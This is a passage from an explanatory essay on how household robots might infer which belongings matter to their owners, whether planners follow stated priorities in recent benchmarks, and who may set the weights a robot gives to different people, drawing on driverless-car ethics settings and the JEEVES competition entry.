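Collin and Ayub observe that some people organise their belongings by emotional attachment, displaying the things they love and hiding the rest. But none of the ten profiles they used to build synthetic users for their tidying test was based on attachment. The profiles were based on criteria such as category, height, reach and frequency of use, so a system could get a perfect score without being able to recognise a keepsake.

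### Who owns what

If a robot can tell that a mug belongs to someone, it has a reason not to throw it away without permission. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, wanted a robot that would throw away an empty drink can but keep a cherished photograph, without a list of permissions for every object. Their system guesses an object's owner from its position, its colour and when each person last handled it.

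It also learns when people stop it. Suppose a robot picks up a mug that seems unused, and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn from this that Casey owns the mug, that it shouldn't pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. If the person says only "Don't throw that away", the robot can work backwards to the owner with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

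P(Maria owns it | ban) = P(ban | Maria owns it) × P(Maria owns it) / P(ban)

Suppose the robot starts with a 40% probability that Maria, the only possible owner, owns the mug, and then learns that the mug is off limits. If owned objects are always off limits and unowned objects never are, the probability that she owns it rises to 1 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 100%. If 30% of unowned objects are also off limits, perhaps because they are hazardous, the probability of a ban is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the probability that she owns the mug rises to 0.4 / 0.58, or about 69%.

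In a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, Tan and colleagues told the robot to throw away everything it was allowed to. It made about 6 mistakes while learning the rules, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed it could throw away anything. However, each owner's blocks were close together, and owners handled them about a hundred times as often as other people did. A keepsake that nobody touches would give the robot much weaker clues.

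Recent use can also mislead the robot about who owns an object when people borrow things. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the role and occupation of each member of a simulated family of three, along with records of who had used each of 34 objects. The model estimated who owned each object, and the system asked the family about any objects whose owner it was unsure of.

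| Method | Objects with exactly the right owner or owners |
|---|---|
| Choose the most recent user | 59% |
| Choose the most frequent user | 65% |
| Language model without questions | 57% |
| Language model with questions | 99% |

Without questions, the language model did no better than choosing the most frequent user. With questions, it was almost always right, but it needed about 28 for the 34 objects. Without the records of use, it reached the same final accuracy but needed about four more questions. The system's guesses about different objects could reinforce one another, and in one run it gave the son's cup to his mother.

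*COOL* (2026) relies on longer observation instead of questions. On a physical robot in an office, it inferred who owned objects from accumulated evidence of how people interacted with them, and it can adapt when ownership changes. It could also handle objects that looked alike, as a robot would have to with Maria's two mugs.

Any of these systems could still misjudge the father's mug. He was its most recent and most frequent user while he was alive, so a robot that keeps those records after his death may conclude that the mug belongs to nobody in the home. Even if the robot correctly identifies Maria as the owner, that doesn't distinguish the mug from the supermarket mug and empty yoghurt pot she also owns. From knowing the owner, the robot can work out whose permission it needs, but not how much she would mind losing the object.

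### What a robot can infer from an intact vase

A home already reflects the preferences of the people who live there, because they have been acting on them for years. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built an algorithm that works backwards from this. In their main example, a woman called Alice has been walking around a room with a vase in the middle. She tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. The robot reasons as follows:

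1. It observes the present state of the room, including that the vase is intact.
2. It assumes that Alice has been acting in the room for a certain number of steps, and considers every history that could have led to the present state.
3. For each possible set of weights, it calculates how likely a person with those weights would have been to produce one of those histories. It assumes that people usually choose the better action but sometimes don't.
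4. It adopts the weights that make the present state most likely, allowing for its initial assumptions about them.

The calculation in the third step is

P(present state | weights) = sum of P(history | weights) over all histories that end in the present state

Suppose the vase is on Alice's usual path, and each time she walks past, it has a 98% chance of staying intact if she cares about it and a 30% chance if she doesn't. After one crossing, an intact vase is about three times as likely if she cares (0.98 / 0.3). After five, it is about 370 times as likely (0.98⁵ / 0.3⁵). If the vase is instead in a corner where Alice never walks, it would stay intact whether she cared about it or not, so its survival is no evidence either way.

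Shah and colleagues tested both cases in small simulated rooms. When the vase was on Alice's path, the robot inferred that she disliked broken vases and went round it. When the vase was far from her path but on the robot's own, the robot gave broken vases a weight of nearly zero and broke it. A robot with a penalty for changing its surroundings, like the one designed by Krakovna and colleagues, avoided the vase in both cases. But in another test, that robot let Alice's toy train run out of power because using up a battery counted as a change. Shah and colleagues' robot inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run, so it put in the other battery.

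The robot broke the distant vase only when it knew where Alice had started. When it considered every possible starting point, these included the purple door, and a careless person taking that route would have broken the vase. The intact vase was therefore some evidence of care, so the robot avoided it. In this case, the robot did better because it knew less about Alice's movements. A robot that had watched Maria for a year would know which corners she never visits, so it could make the same mistake with objects there.

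The robot's inferences also depend on how long it assumes Alice has been in the room. A longer time makes an intact vase stronger evidence that she cares about it, but can make her seem indifferent to other things. In a test with apple trees, the robot saw two apples in a basket. It inferred that Alice wanted apples if it assumed she had taken a few steps to pick them, but that she didn't want them much if it assumed she had taken 100.

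If Maria kept her father's mug on a counter where she cooks every day, its survival would be good evidence that she cares about it, as with the vase on Alice's path. But the mug is at the back of a shelf, where its survival is weaker evidence, as with the vase in the corner. People often keep fragile treasures out of harm's way, so the better Maria protects the mug, the less a robot can infer from finding it intact, unless the robot knows how the mug got there. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm also needs a complete model of how the room works and a handwritten list of features. Both would be hard to supply for a real home.

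### Why inference tends to undervalue keepsakes

The examples so far suggest a general argument against relying on inference:

1. Methods that infer value from behaviour mostly measure how often people use an object or how much effort they spend on it.
2. People seldom use or handle many of their keepsakes.
3. When these methods find little use or effort, they assign a low value.
4. They therefore tend to assign low values to many keepsakes.

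The claim about use and effort is true of habitual convenience, ownership guesses based on who handles what, and Alice's apples. It is less true of choices and corrections. If Maria pushes the robot's arm away from the mug, she shows how much the mug matters to her, even if she rarely drinks from it. But the robot has few chances to observe choices or corrections involving something at the back of a shelf.

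The claim that people seldom use their keepsakes is based on examples rather than statistics. Wedding dresses at the back of wardrobes and a forgotten brooch in an attic support it, but a child's blanket and a favourite cap are counterexamples. Even if only a minority of keepsakes lie unused, those are the ones the robot is most likely to throw away.

The weakest step is inferring a low value from little evidence. If the robot learns nothing about a mug, it can keep its starting estimate, and the earlier default of 8 points is enough to make it take the detour. Shah and colleagues' robot gave the distant vase almost no weight, presumably because its starting assumptions favoured weights near zero. A more cautious starting estimate would correct that, but it would not correct a method that treats disuse as evidence of low value. A robot using the formula for habitual convenience would still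 move the mug to the back of the cupboard.

### Display, dusting and moving house

People show care in many ways besides use. Marshall, Bly and Brun-Cottan (2007), in *The Long Term Fate of Our Digital Belongings*, found this with computer files. Their main interviews were with twelve people, mostly at their own computers at home. The participants found it hard to state or predict the value of individual files, but they readily showed it through actions such as copying a file to a CD or sending it to a friend.

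One participant had kept 11,230 emails and said that losing them all would probably not be so bad. But when the researchers went through some of the older messages with this person, they learned that the participant had deliberately kept some as reminders of people and events that would otherwise be forgotten. A robot that relied on the first answer would have treated all the emails as safe to delete.

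The study also gives a reason not to treat neglect as indifference. Most of the participants or their families had already lost valuable files, including irreplaceable photographs. They believed in making copies, but had no blank CD or hadn't noticed that their backups had stopped working. Likewise, Maria might treasure the mug and still leave it too close to the edge of the shelf. Marshall and colleagues studied files, which people can protect by copying, so the robot would need to look for other signs of care for a mug.

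The table shows how much a few such signs might change the robot's estimate of the chance that a chipped mug is a keepsake. The robot starts at 2% and updates this with Bayes' rule. The percentages are invented.

| What the robot knows about the mug | Share of keepsakes | Share of ordinary mugs | Updated chance of a keepsake |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is on a living-room shelf, away from the other mugs | 40% | 2% | 29% |
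| It survived a move for which Maria packed everything herself | 95% | 40% | 4.6% |
| It survived a move for which a removal firm packed everything | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Nobody has used it for a year, but Maria has kept it | 60% | 30% | 3.9% |

A house move can be useful evidence of what an owner values, but only if the owner decides separately whether to keep each object, such as a chipped mug. Marshall and colleagues found that people often moved their files wholesale from an old computer to a new one, so a file kept through such a move may only have been copied along with the rest.

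In the last row of the table, a year without use raises the estimated value of a chipped mug, which reverses the usual treatment of disuse. The owner may keep the mug for sentimental reasons, but it may also be clutter, so the increase is small. A planner based on habitual convenience would move the mug out of reach after a year without use.

By the previous section's figures, the robot should ask about a mug if the chance that it is a keepsake is between 1/600 and 1/2. Each sign in the table, on its own, leaves the chance within that range. If the first two signs are independent, together they raise the chance to about 49%, and a little more evidence would let the robot leave the mug alone without asking. To throw the mug away without asking, the robot would need strong evidence in the other direction, a sign about 12 times as common among ordinary mugs as among keepsakes.

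It is hard to tell how much someone values an object from whether they display it or store it, unless you know the person. Some people put the things they love on a shelf, while others wrap them in tissue paper and keep them in a drawer. People also display presents they dislike in case the giver visits. The robot would first have to learn which of these its user tends to do, perhaps from a few objects the user has already told it about.

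How Maria dusts may be a better sign of what she values. If she lifts the mug with both hands, wipes the shelf and puts the mug back in exactly the same place, she is taking trouble over something she hardly uses. But the robot loses this evidence once it takes over the dusting, so it would learn most by watching how she does the housework before doing it for her.

A language model could also guess from an object's appearance. Inscriptions are one clue, but a mug printed with "World's Best Dad" might have come from a charity shop. Hu and colleagues argue that current vision-language models can't reliably infer facts about a particular person's belongings from appearance alone. The father's mug has no inscription, only a chip. A family photograph of him drinking from it would help only if the chip were visible, because Maria has another mug of the same make.

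Such guesses are most useful for protecting things. Throwing away a keepsake is much worse than keeping an ordinary mug, so the robot can protect an object on weak evidence that it is a keepsake, but should not throw anything away just because it has found no such evidence.

### An experiment with real keepsakes

The experiments on ownership and arrangement described above mostly used simulated families, coloured blocks, synthetic users or pictures of household objects. To measure how often inference misses a keepsake, researchers would have to test it on things that people own and care about. They could use a robot or cameras to record volunteers' homes for a full year, so as to include birthdays and other anniversaries. The system would then predict how much the owner would mind losing each object in a random sample from the whole home, including the attic. The sample should be random because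 people can overlook their own keepsakes, as the chatbot study by Xu and colleagues suggested.

The researchers would have to record the predictions before interviewing anyone, since talking about a mug might change how its owner treats it. They would also need more than one measure of value, so they could ask owners how much they would mind losing each object, whether they would swap it for an identical copy, and whether the robot may throw it away. If the answers conflicted, the researchers could return a few months later to see which answers had changed.

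The most important measures of success are the share of keepsakes the robot would have thrown away and the number of questions it would have saved the owner. Average accuracy would be a poor measure, because a robot that called everything ordinary would be right about most objects in a home. Showing that mistakes are rare takes a large sample. If the robot made no mistakes on 300 keepsakes, the researchers could be about 95% confident that its true error rate was below 1%. At ten keepsakes per home, that would take 30 homes.

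To test whether measuring only use undervalues keepsakes, the researchers could compare keepsakes that people use often with those they hardly touch. If it does, a system that measures only use should miss far more of the rarely touched ones. The researchers could then add evidence of whether people display the keepsakes, dust them or take them along when they move house, and measure how much the gap shrinks.

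## Whether robot planners follow the priorities they are given

Maria's robot may have learned, by asking her or by watching her dust, that her father's mug is worth 300 points, but that value protects the mug only if it affects which route the planner chooses. It always does in a planner that multiplies weights by features. Many newer planners, however, are vision-language models, which receive the user's priorities as text and can still choose the short route past the mug.

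### Stated, stored and followed priorities

Maria states a priority when she says, for example, "Don't throw out anything of my father's." The robot has stored the priority if its memory still contains it the next time she asks for a clear-out. It follows the priority if it then acts differently than it would have without it.

A robot can store a priority that its user never stated. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a software assistant that made a suggestion about buying audiobooks, which the user ignored, asking instead when their passport expired. The memory software still recorded the suggestion as the user's preference. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four AI agents in the test acted on the false record without checking. Similarly, if a household robot offered to donate chipped crockery and its user changed the subject, the robot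 could record the offer as the user's preference.

A planner can also store a priority correctly but not follow it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 chatbot and memory systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users. For each preference, they asked the system a direct question, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies, and separately gave it a task where the answer mattered, such as planning a spring picnic. Even the best systems acted on at most about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. They did worst on preferences related to health and therapy.

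Recall also depended on how the user expressed the preference. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99% of the preferences users stated directly, but only 49% of those that came up in passing, for instance in an email the user wanted polished. If Maria mentions her father's mug only while talking about something else, the robot may never store the fact.

Systems often fail to follow a user's preferences well even when told exactly what they are. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of personal assistants, providing the preferences raised the share that the assistant identified correctly from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that followed them well rose only from 24% to 59%.

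Watching a robot once is not enough to tell whether it follows a priority. If it goes round the mug, it may be acting on Maria's instruction, or it may avoid all crockery. A better test is to change the priority and see whether the route changes.

### The RobotValues scenes

Han, Kim and Jo (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Robot Values*, using household scenes in which a robot has several reasonable options. Their benchmark, RobotValues, contains 8,707 scenes and 59,612 possible actions, about seven per scene.

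AI models produced nearly all of the dataset. For each scene, a language model wrote a situation to fit a room, a time of day and the details of a real World Values Survey respondent from one of 64 countries. Models then wrote one possible action for each of 17 values, taken from a list of household robot norms and the *HRI Value Compass*, the designers' list described earlier. A model predicted how each person in the scene would react to each action and inferred from those reactions which value the action actually served. An image generator then drew the scene from the robot's point of view. Automated checks and about 30 hours of manual image review removed nearly half of the initial 16,000 scenes.

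In one scene, a robot is clearing a storage area to make room for a shelving unit, moving boxes and other items into bins for donation or disposal. It comes in with an empty bin and finds a woman absorbed in the personal mementos in an open box. It could wait, ask her about the box, leave her alone with it or carry on with another box, and each choice would put a different value first.

### Default choices and instructed choices

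Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models that roboticists use. They first asked each model to pick the most appropriate action five times per scene, with the options in a different order each time. The models tended to favour safety and accommodation, which means fitting in with what people are doing, over privacy and the protection of sensitive information. In the mementos example, a robot that favours accommodation would probably wait for the woman to finish. That would protect her things only because she happened to be there.

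The researchers then told the models which value to put first and counted an answer as correct if the chosen action served that value. The table separates cases where the requested value matched the model's default choice from cases where it conflicted. For comparison, the last row shows calculated results for a hypothetical model that always repeats its default.

| | Requested value matches default | Requested value conflicts with default |
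|---|---|---|
| Ten models | 65–80% | 13–25% |
| Choosing at random | About 35% | About 20% |
| Ignoring the instruction | 100% | 0% |

When the instruction conflicted with the default, six of the ten models did worse than chance. But they did not simply ignore the instruction and follow the default, or they would have scored close to 0% in these cases and close to 100% when the two agreed. Something, perhaps the instruction or the order of the options, shifted their choices, but not reliably towards the value they were told to prioritise. For a user, this may be worse than a robot that always follows its default, because she could at least learn to predict what that robot will do.

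One explanation is that the models could not tell which action served which value. Han and colleagues tested this by asking each model which value a given action served. The models did better on conflicting requests when they had recognised the value correctly, but even then they chose the right action only 16–29% of the time.

### What small models and synthetic scenes leave open

Most of the ten models have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Han and colleagues chose them because they are relevant to robotics, and left out general-purpose closed models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They considered Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a closed model made for robots, but running it on more than 8,000 images would have cost too much and taken too long. The results are therefore of little relevance to robots that send their planning to a large model over the internet,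 and more relevant to robots that plan on their own hardware.

The answer key also came from a model, which assigned each action to one of ten norms. If it assigned an action wrongly, a planner could lose a point for a sensible choice. This probably explains only part of the failure, since a model that the researchers later trained on the same labels scored 78% on scenes it had not seen. (It may have picked up some of the labelling model's habits along the way.)

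The scenes leave out the hardest problem on Maria's shelf, which is that an object's value can depend on a history the robot cannot see. Han and colleagues told the models that wrote the scenes not to make a choice difficult solely through private memories, prior agreements or other invisible facts. A robot can see that the woman with the mementos is absorbed in them, but it cannot see that a chipped mug belonged to someone's father. None of the ten norms is about belongings either. RobotValues measures whether a planner can put a named value first, so a planner could pass and still throw out the mug because it did not know the mug mattered.

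### Larger models with a priority order

Larger models do much better when the priorities concern measurable resource use. *HygieneRoboBench* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave planners written descriptions of 624 household jobs in which a robot could spread contamination through its grippers. In one, a robot has to arrange fruit after touching a dirty spoon, and it can wash or replace the contact pad on its gripper. It should wash the pad if the user wants to save replacement parts, and replace it if the user wants to save water.

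The benchmark includes 25 pairs of jobs that differ only in the user's order of priorities, and reversing the order changes which plan is better. To get a pair right, a planner had to find the best possible safe plan under each order, so a planner that ignored the order could hardly succeed.

| Planner | Pairs right, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol with a separate solver | 24 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 23 |
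| GPT-5.6-Sol | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 7 |
| Separate solver with a simple text reader | 6 |

The failures in RobotValues are therefore not a general limit of language models. But the two tests differ in more than model size. Chen and colleagues gave the planners complete rules and a cost for every action, so a careful planner could calculate the answer, whereas there is no way to calculate how much privacy a woman loses when a robot stands beside her while she reads old letters.

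Models had more difficulty with looser preferences in Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), *AdaPlanBench*. Ten models planned 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit, without being told all the constraints. Some constraints concerned the home, such as having no iron, and others the user, such as a worry about very hot tools. The benchmark revealed a constraint only when a model's plan broke it, and the model then had to revise the plan. GPT-5 did best, producing a workable plan that met every constraint in 68% of tasks.

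After being told about a constraint, the models broke it again an average of 0.50 times per task for users' constraints and 0.30 times for constraints about the home. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single preference can rule out many tools. "No iron" removes one option, but a dislike of heat also removes the hairdryer and the steamer, which the model has to infer.

### Memory for personally meaningful objects

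Maria is unlikely to describe the mug in full every time. She will say "Dad's mug" and expect the robot to know which one she means. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) introduced a benchmark called MEMENTO to test this, with 438 tasks in 12 simulated homes. The robot first did a task with a full instruction that identified the user's favourite cup. Later it got the same task with a vaguer instruction, such as "Place my favourite mug on the table", and had to use its memory of the first attempt. The researchers put similar objects nearby, such as a red cup beside the blue one, so the robot could not succeed just by finding a cup.

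The robot had perfect vision and motor skills, and the five memories it received always included the ones it needed. Nearly all of the drop in success therefore came from how the language model used those memories.

| Model | Full instruction | One memory needed | Two memories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 85% | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 91% | 67% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 90% | 67% | 8% |
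| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 94% | 64% | 33% |

Most of the drop in performance on single memories came from routines, such as how the user sets up a desk for remote work. The models did well when they had to recall what one object meant to someone, such as a graduation gift from a grandmother. This is encouraging for the mug, although the models only had to find the right object, not decide how much risk to take with it. Requests that combined two such objects were harder, and lowered even GPT-4o's success rate by 21 percentage points.

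When the models failed to use a memory, they often fell back on common sense. One model, asked to set up for "playtime", put the toys on a table in the TV room, although its memory showed that this user wanted them on the bench. A robot handling a keepsake has to override common sense. Giving the models more memories at once made the problem worse. Storing personal facts in a separate, organised profile improved results for all the models tested, particularly on routines.

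These models date from 2024, and current ones would presumably score higher. The benchmark's main lesson for designers is probably that a robot should look up the few facts about the objects in front of it instead of loading everything it has stored about Maria.

### Preferences about how the robot moves

A robot still has to turn a planner's choice into movement. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Its benchmark has 312 simulated tasks and 37 preferences of three types. A motion preference might be to keep away from a certain object, and a skill preference to pick up a mug by its handle. The third type, a user profile, affects what the robot should choose. For example, it should put the mug on a coaster for someone who likes to protect table surfaces.

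Li and colleagues scored task success and preference satisfaction separately, but counted preference satisfaction as zero if the task failed. The table shows the results for π0.5, the best of six models, before and after training on demonstrations of the preferences.

| Type of preference | Task success before training | Satisfaction before training | Satisfaction after training | Satisfaction after training, new room layout |
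|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 98% | 24% | 85% | 43% |
| Skill | 100% | 25% | 77% | 27% |
| User profile | 19% | 19% | 85% | 21% |

Before training, the robot nearly always finished tasks that came with a motion or skill preference, but it mostly disregarded the preference. A test that measured only task success would have rated it almost perfect. On Maria's shelf, this robot would clear everything as she asked, without regard for how close it passed to the mug.

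When a preference was incompatible with the task, the robot completed the task in 33% of trials, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in 38%. The benchmark did not allow the robot to stop and ask. Doing neither could be the most dangerous outcome when the robot is holding a fragile object.

### Prompting, training or a separate rule

The simplest way to make a planner follow a priority is to put the priority in its prompt, which helps, but not enough. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied AI coding agents whose users had corrected them in the past, for example by telling them to delete temporary files. In new tasks, the agents met 32% of the relevant preferences without any record of the corrections and 55% with the rules in the prompt. Including only the relevant rules made no real difference. Repetition does not help much either. When Liu and colleagues restated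 every known constraint at each turn, more plans met the constraints, but for three of the four models tested, the share that also worked well rose by less than three percentage points.

More specific wording may help. All ten models in RobotValues did better on conflicting requests when the researchers replaced a general norm with a description of what was at stake in the scene, although the best reached only 31%. Maria should probably say "let me look through that box before you take it" rather than "respect my autonomy".

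Training has a larger effect. Han and colleagues trained one of their smallest models, with 2 billion parameters, to choose the action that served whichever value the prompt named. Its accuracy on conflicting requests rose from 18% to 78%. Because the model learned to follow the prompt rather than favour one value, a manufacturer could train it once for all its customers. The improvement was smaller outside the benchmark, with accuracy on a test of chatbot replies rising only from 48% to 53.5%.

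LIBERO-PeRM shows the same weakness in a form that matters more at home. Moving to a new layout cut average preference satisfaction from 82% to 28%, so a robot might stop following Maria's preferences after she rearranges the living room. Preference training can also damage other abilities. When the researchers taught the robot ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards, it completed 52% of tasks that involved no preference, compared with 91% when it learned both together.

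The remaining option is to have the model only describe the situation and let a separate program apply the user's priorities. In *CATWAY*, for example, a loss matrix determines whether the robot acts, asks or refuses. In HygieneRoboBench, GPT-5.6-Sol produced 108 invalid plans when it worked alone. When it only interpreted the request and a solver did the planning, there were no invalid plans, although the combined system sometimes found no plan or wrongly declared a job impossible. The same type of solver did badly when paired with a simple text reader, mostly because it returned no plan. The separate program therefore still needs a capable model to describe the situation.

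It also matters which decision the program takes over. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household agent numerical weights for seven values of its own, such as achievement and stewardship. A language model weighs the values and picks a goal, then a conventional planner works out the steps. The planner prevents impossible plans, but the language model could still misjudge the weights. For Maria's mug, the separate program should do the weighing.

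A program can also leave the choice to the model and then check it. When Zhou and colleagues turned their rules into explicit checks on what the coding agents did, compliance rose from 54% to 70%. A check returns "unknown" if there is too little evidence to decide, and "unknown" does not count as a pass. A robot could run such a check before dropping anything into a bin. If it could not tell whether a jumper had belonged to Maria's father, it would put the jumper aside.

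Even at the best of these percentages, the robot would poorly protect something it passes every week. Suppose the robot takes the detour whenever it follows Maria's priority, and otherwise takes the short route with its 10% risk. The table shows the chance that the mug breaks within 52 weekly visits, if each visit is independent.

| Visits on which the robot follows the priority | Chance that the mug breaks within a year |
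|---|---|
| 55% | 91% |
| 78% | 69% |
| 99% | 5% |

To keep the chance below 1%, the robot could disregard her priority on no more than about one visit in 500. No result from prompting or training comes close to that. A program that multiplies 300 by the risk would never disregard her priority, but it would still fail whenever the vision system mistook her father's mug for the supermarket one. If that happened on one visit in ten, the mug would have a 41% chance of breaking within the year. A tag under the mug might then protect it more than a better planner would.

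## People, shared homes and the limits of one user's authority

Maria can value one mug at 300 points and another at 2 without wronging anyone, because both mugs are hers. Her visitors include her sister, her four-year-old niece and her brother-in-law Paul, whom she dislikes. A settings screen could list these people below the mugs, with Maria at 1, her sister at 0.8 and Paul at 0.1. Whether Maria should be able to set those numbers depends on how the planner uses them.

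### Serving people and protecting them

The numbers could determine whom the robot helps first and how much effort it makes for each person. If Paul's waiting time counts a tenth as much as Maria's, she gets her tea first and he gets his a few minutes later. The same numbers could also determine how much risk of injury the robot will impose on someone to get its work done.

Suppose the shortest path from the kettle to Maria's chair passes Paul's elbow, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of scalding him. If a scald counts as a loss of 10,000 points, the expected loss is 1 point, so the robot takes a detour that loses only 0.5 points. If the planner multiplies the scald by Paul's weight of 0.1, the expected loss falls to 0.1 points and the robot carries hot tea past his elbow, even though Maria only wanted to be served first.

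The planner therefore needs separate numbers for service and for protection. There is a simple argument that only the service numbers are Maria's to set:

1. The robot's time belongs to Maria, and she may spend it on whomever she likes.
2. Paul has no claim to that time, so he loses nothing of his own if his tea comes last.
3. He does have a claim not to be scalded, whoever owns the robot.
4. Maria may accept a risk to her own body, but she can't accept one on Paul's behalf.
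5. She may therefore decide how well the robot serves Paul, but not how carefully it avoids hurting him.

The claim that Paul loses nothing is the weakest step. If he has collapsed in the hall, or if an elderly aunt in the spare room relies on the robot for water and tablets, late help does harm. Help should count as protection whenever someone needs it and can't get it another way.

Rescue is harder to classify. In a fire, most people would forgive Maria for carrying out her niece before a guest, and she may want her robot to do the same. The robot wouldn't injure the guest by helping the niece first, but the guest could still die. A cautious designer might therefore let Maria's preference decide only when the robot has about the same chance of saving either person.

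| Who | What Maria may set | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A guest | Whose tea comes first, which rooms are private | The limit on risk of injury |
| Paul | Whether the robot runs errands for him at all | The same limit, and help in an emergency |
| Her niece | House rules, within what the girl's parents allow | A stricter limit, and no access to pills or knives |
| A cat | How much trouble the robot takes for it | A ban on hurting it to save effort |

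A parent can decide far more for a child, including bedtimes, food and films, than a host can for a guest, but holds that authority for the child's benefit. A child also needs a stricter safety limit than an adult, because children are worse at keeping out of the way of a robot's moving arm.

Maria's cat is her property in many legal systems, but it can suffer, so she shouldn't be able to set its value as freely as a mug's. The robot should give the cat a minimum of care that she can't remove. Above that minimum, she may value it as highly as she likes, because the planner applies the rule against injuring people before it uses her values.

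### The dispute over ethics settings in driverless cars

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about who should decide how a driverless car values people's lives. Such a car might have to choose between hitting a pedestrian and swerving in a way that could kill its passenger. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposed a dial that lets the passenger make this choice in advance. Its basic version has altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings.

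A second version can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. The setting is the weight on the passenger's life, and the pedestrian's life gets the rest, so a setting of 0.6 gives the pedestrian a weight of 0.4. The car multiplies each person's weight by that person's probability of death and chooses the option with the lower result.

| Weight on passenger | Chance that swerving kills the passenger | Chance that staying on course kills the pedestrian | Result for swerving | Result for staying | Car's choice |
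|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Stay |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | Stay |

The case for the knob is partly legal. A human driver who stays on course to save their own life may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people who face a serious danger they did not cause. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, so the defence is doubtful. With a knob, the passenger whose life is at stake makes the choice, so the defence may apply again, although they could still owe compensation. Contissa and colleagues also worry that people would refuse to buy cars with a compulsory impartial setting, even if those cars were much safer than human drivers. If manufacturers chose the setting, competition for buyers would push them towards protecting passengers.

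Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defended a mandatory setting, the same in every car, that minimises the risk of harm to people in traffic. They argued that personal settings would lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Suppose everybody is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian, and with impartial cars each person's lifetime risk of dying in such a crash is 2 in 100,000. A selfish setting lowers its owner's risk by 1, but if everyone else has one, their cars add 3. Whatever the others do, each person is safer with a selfish car. If everyone chooses one, the risk is 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 in 100,000, twice what it was. (The figures are invented.)

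Surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues in 2015 support both sides. Most respondents were comfortable with cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in one that protects its passengers, a combination that leads to a prisoner's dilemma. Most also seemed to disapprove of a law requiring the impartial setting, which supports the worry that people would reject such cars.

Jason Millar argues that designers should leave the choice to the user where they reasonably can. In his example, Steve's car is approaching a narrow mountain tunnel when a child falls in the road. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. If its maker has programmed it always to protect the passenger, the car will hit the child, even if Steve feels obliged to risk his own life for a child. Millar calls overriding Steve's choice in this way paternalism, and compares it to how doctors once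 made decisions for their patients.

This is a good argument for letting Steve give up some of his own safety, but a much weaker one for letting him reduce the child's, because the child has no access to the settings. Contissa and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. They doubt it would be lawful for the car to kill the pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk, as it does in the last row of the table and would at any setting above about 0.91. They leave it to each legal system to set the threshold for acceptable selfishness, and a manufacturer whose knob allowed settings beyond it would share the liability.

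Others would restrict the choice further or abolish it. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues for having no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. But if a planner adds up penalties, leaving people out would give them zero weight, as with the vase in the box-moving robot's path. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the German Ethics Commission ruled out decisions based on people's personal attributes in 2017 and put human life before property. The commission's report helped lead to Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, but *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) still describes the law's approach to moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes software that shifts risk from vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, to the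 car, but also treats some user choice as important.

Unlike a car, a household robot can usually slow down or stop. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests that users of care robots might choose their own ethics settings, for instance for more or less privacy, while the law might fix those of cars. One person's choice about privacy need not injure anyone. Where injury is possible, Gogoll and Müller's argument about cars also applies to household robots, because Maria also visits Paul. If each of their robots is careless with the other's family, both families are worse off. Millar's point applies too, so Maria could ask the robot to carry the tea past her own elbow instead of her guest's, as long as the risk stays within the safety floor.

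### JEEVES and the single mother's household

In 2021, a robotics conference held a competition to design an ethical robot for one difficult home. The robot had to fetch things for a single mother who works as a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The house contained alcohol, the mother's work papers and her handgun. Seven teams tried the task, but only one, from the University of Toronto, submitted a full entry, according to Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021).

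The team called its design JEEVES and based it on preventing harm, respecting privacy and treating the robot as an extension of the mother. These principles led to five rules:

- Only an object's owner can have it delivered, and the owner can have it delivered to anyone in the house.
- The robot refuses any delivery that would create a hazard.
- It delivers no alcohol while the mother is out.
- Whoever receives an object must know how to use it without damaging it.
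- The robot refuses if someone for whom the object is dangerous is near the person asking.

If the daughter asks the robot to bring the baby chocolate while the dog is in the room, the robot refuses, because chocolate is poisonous to dogs. It brings the boyfriend a drink only if the mother asks, and it gives the mother's work papers only to her.

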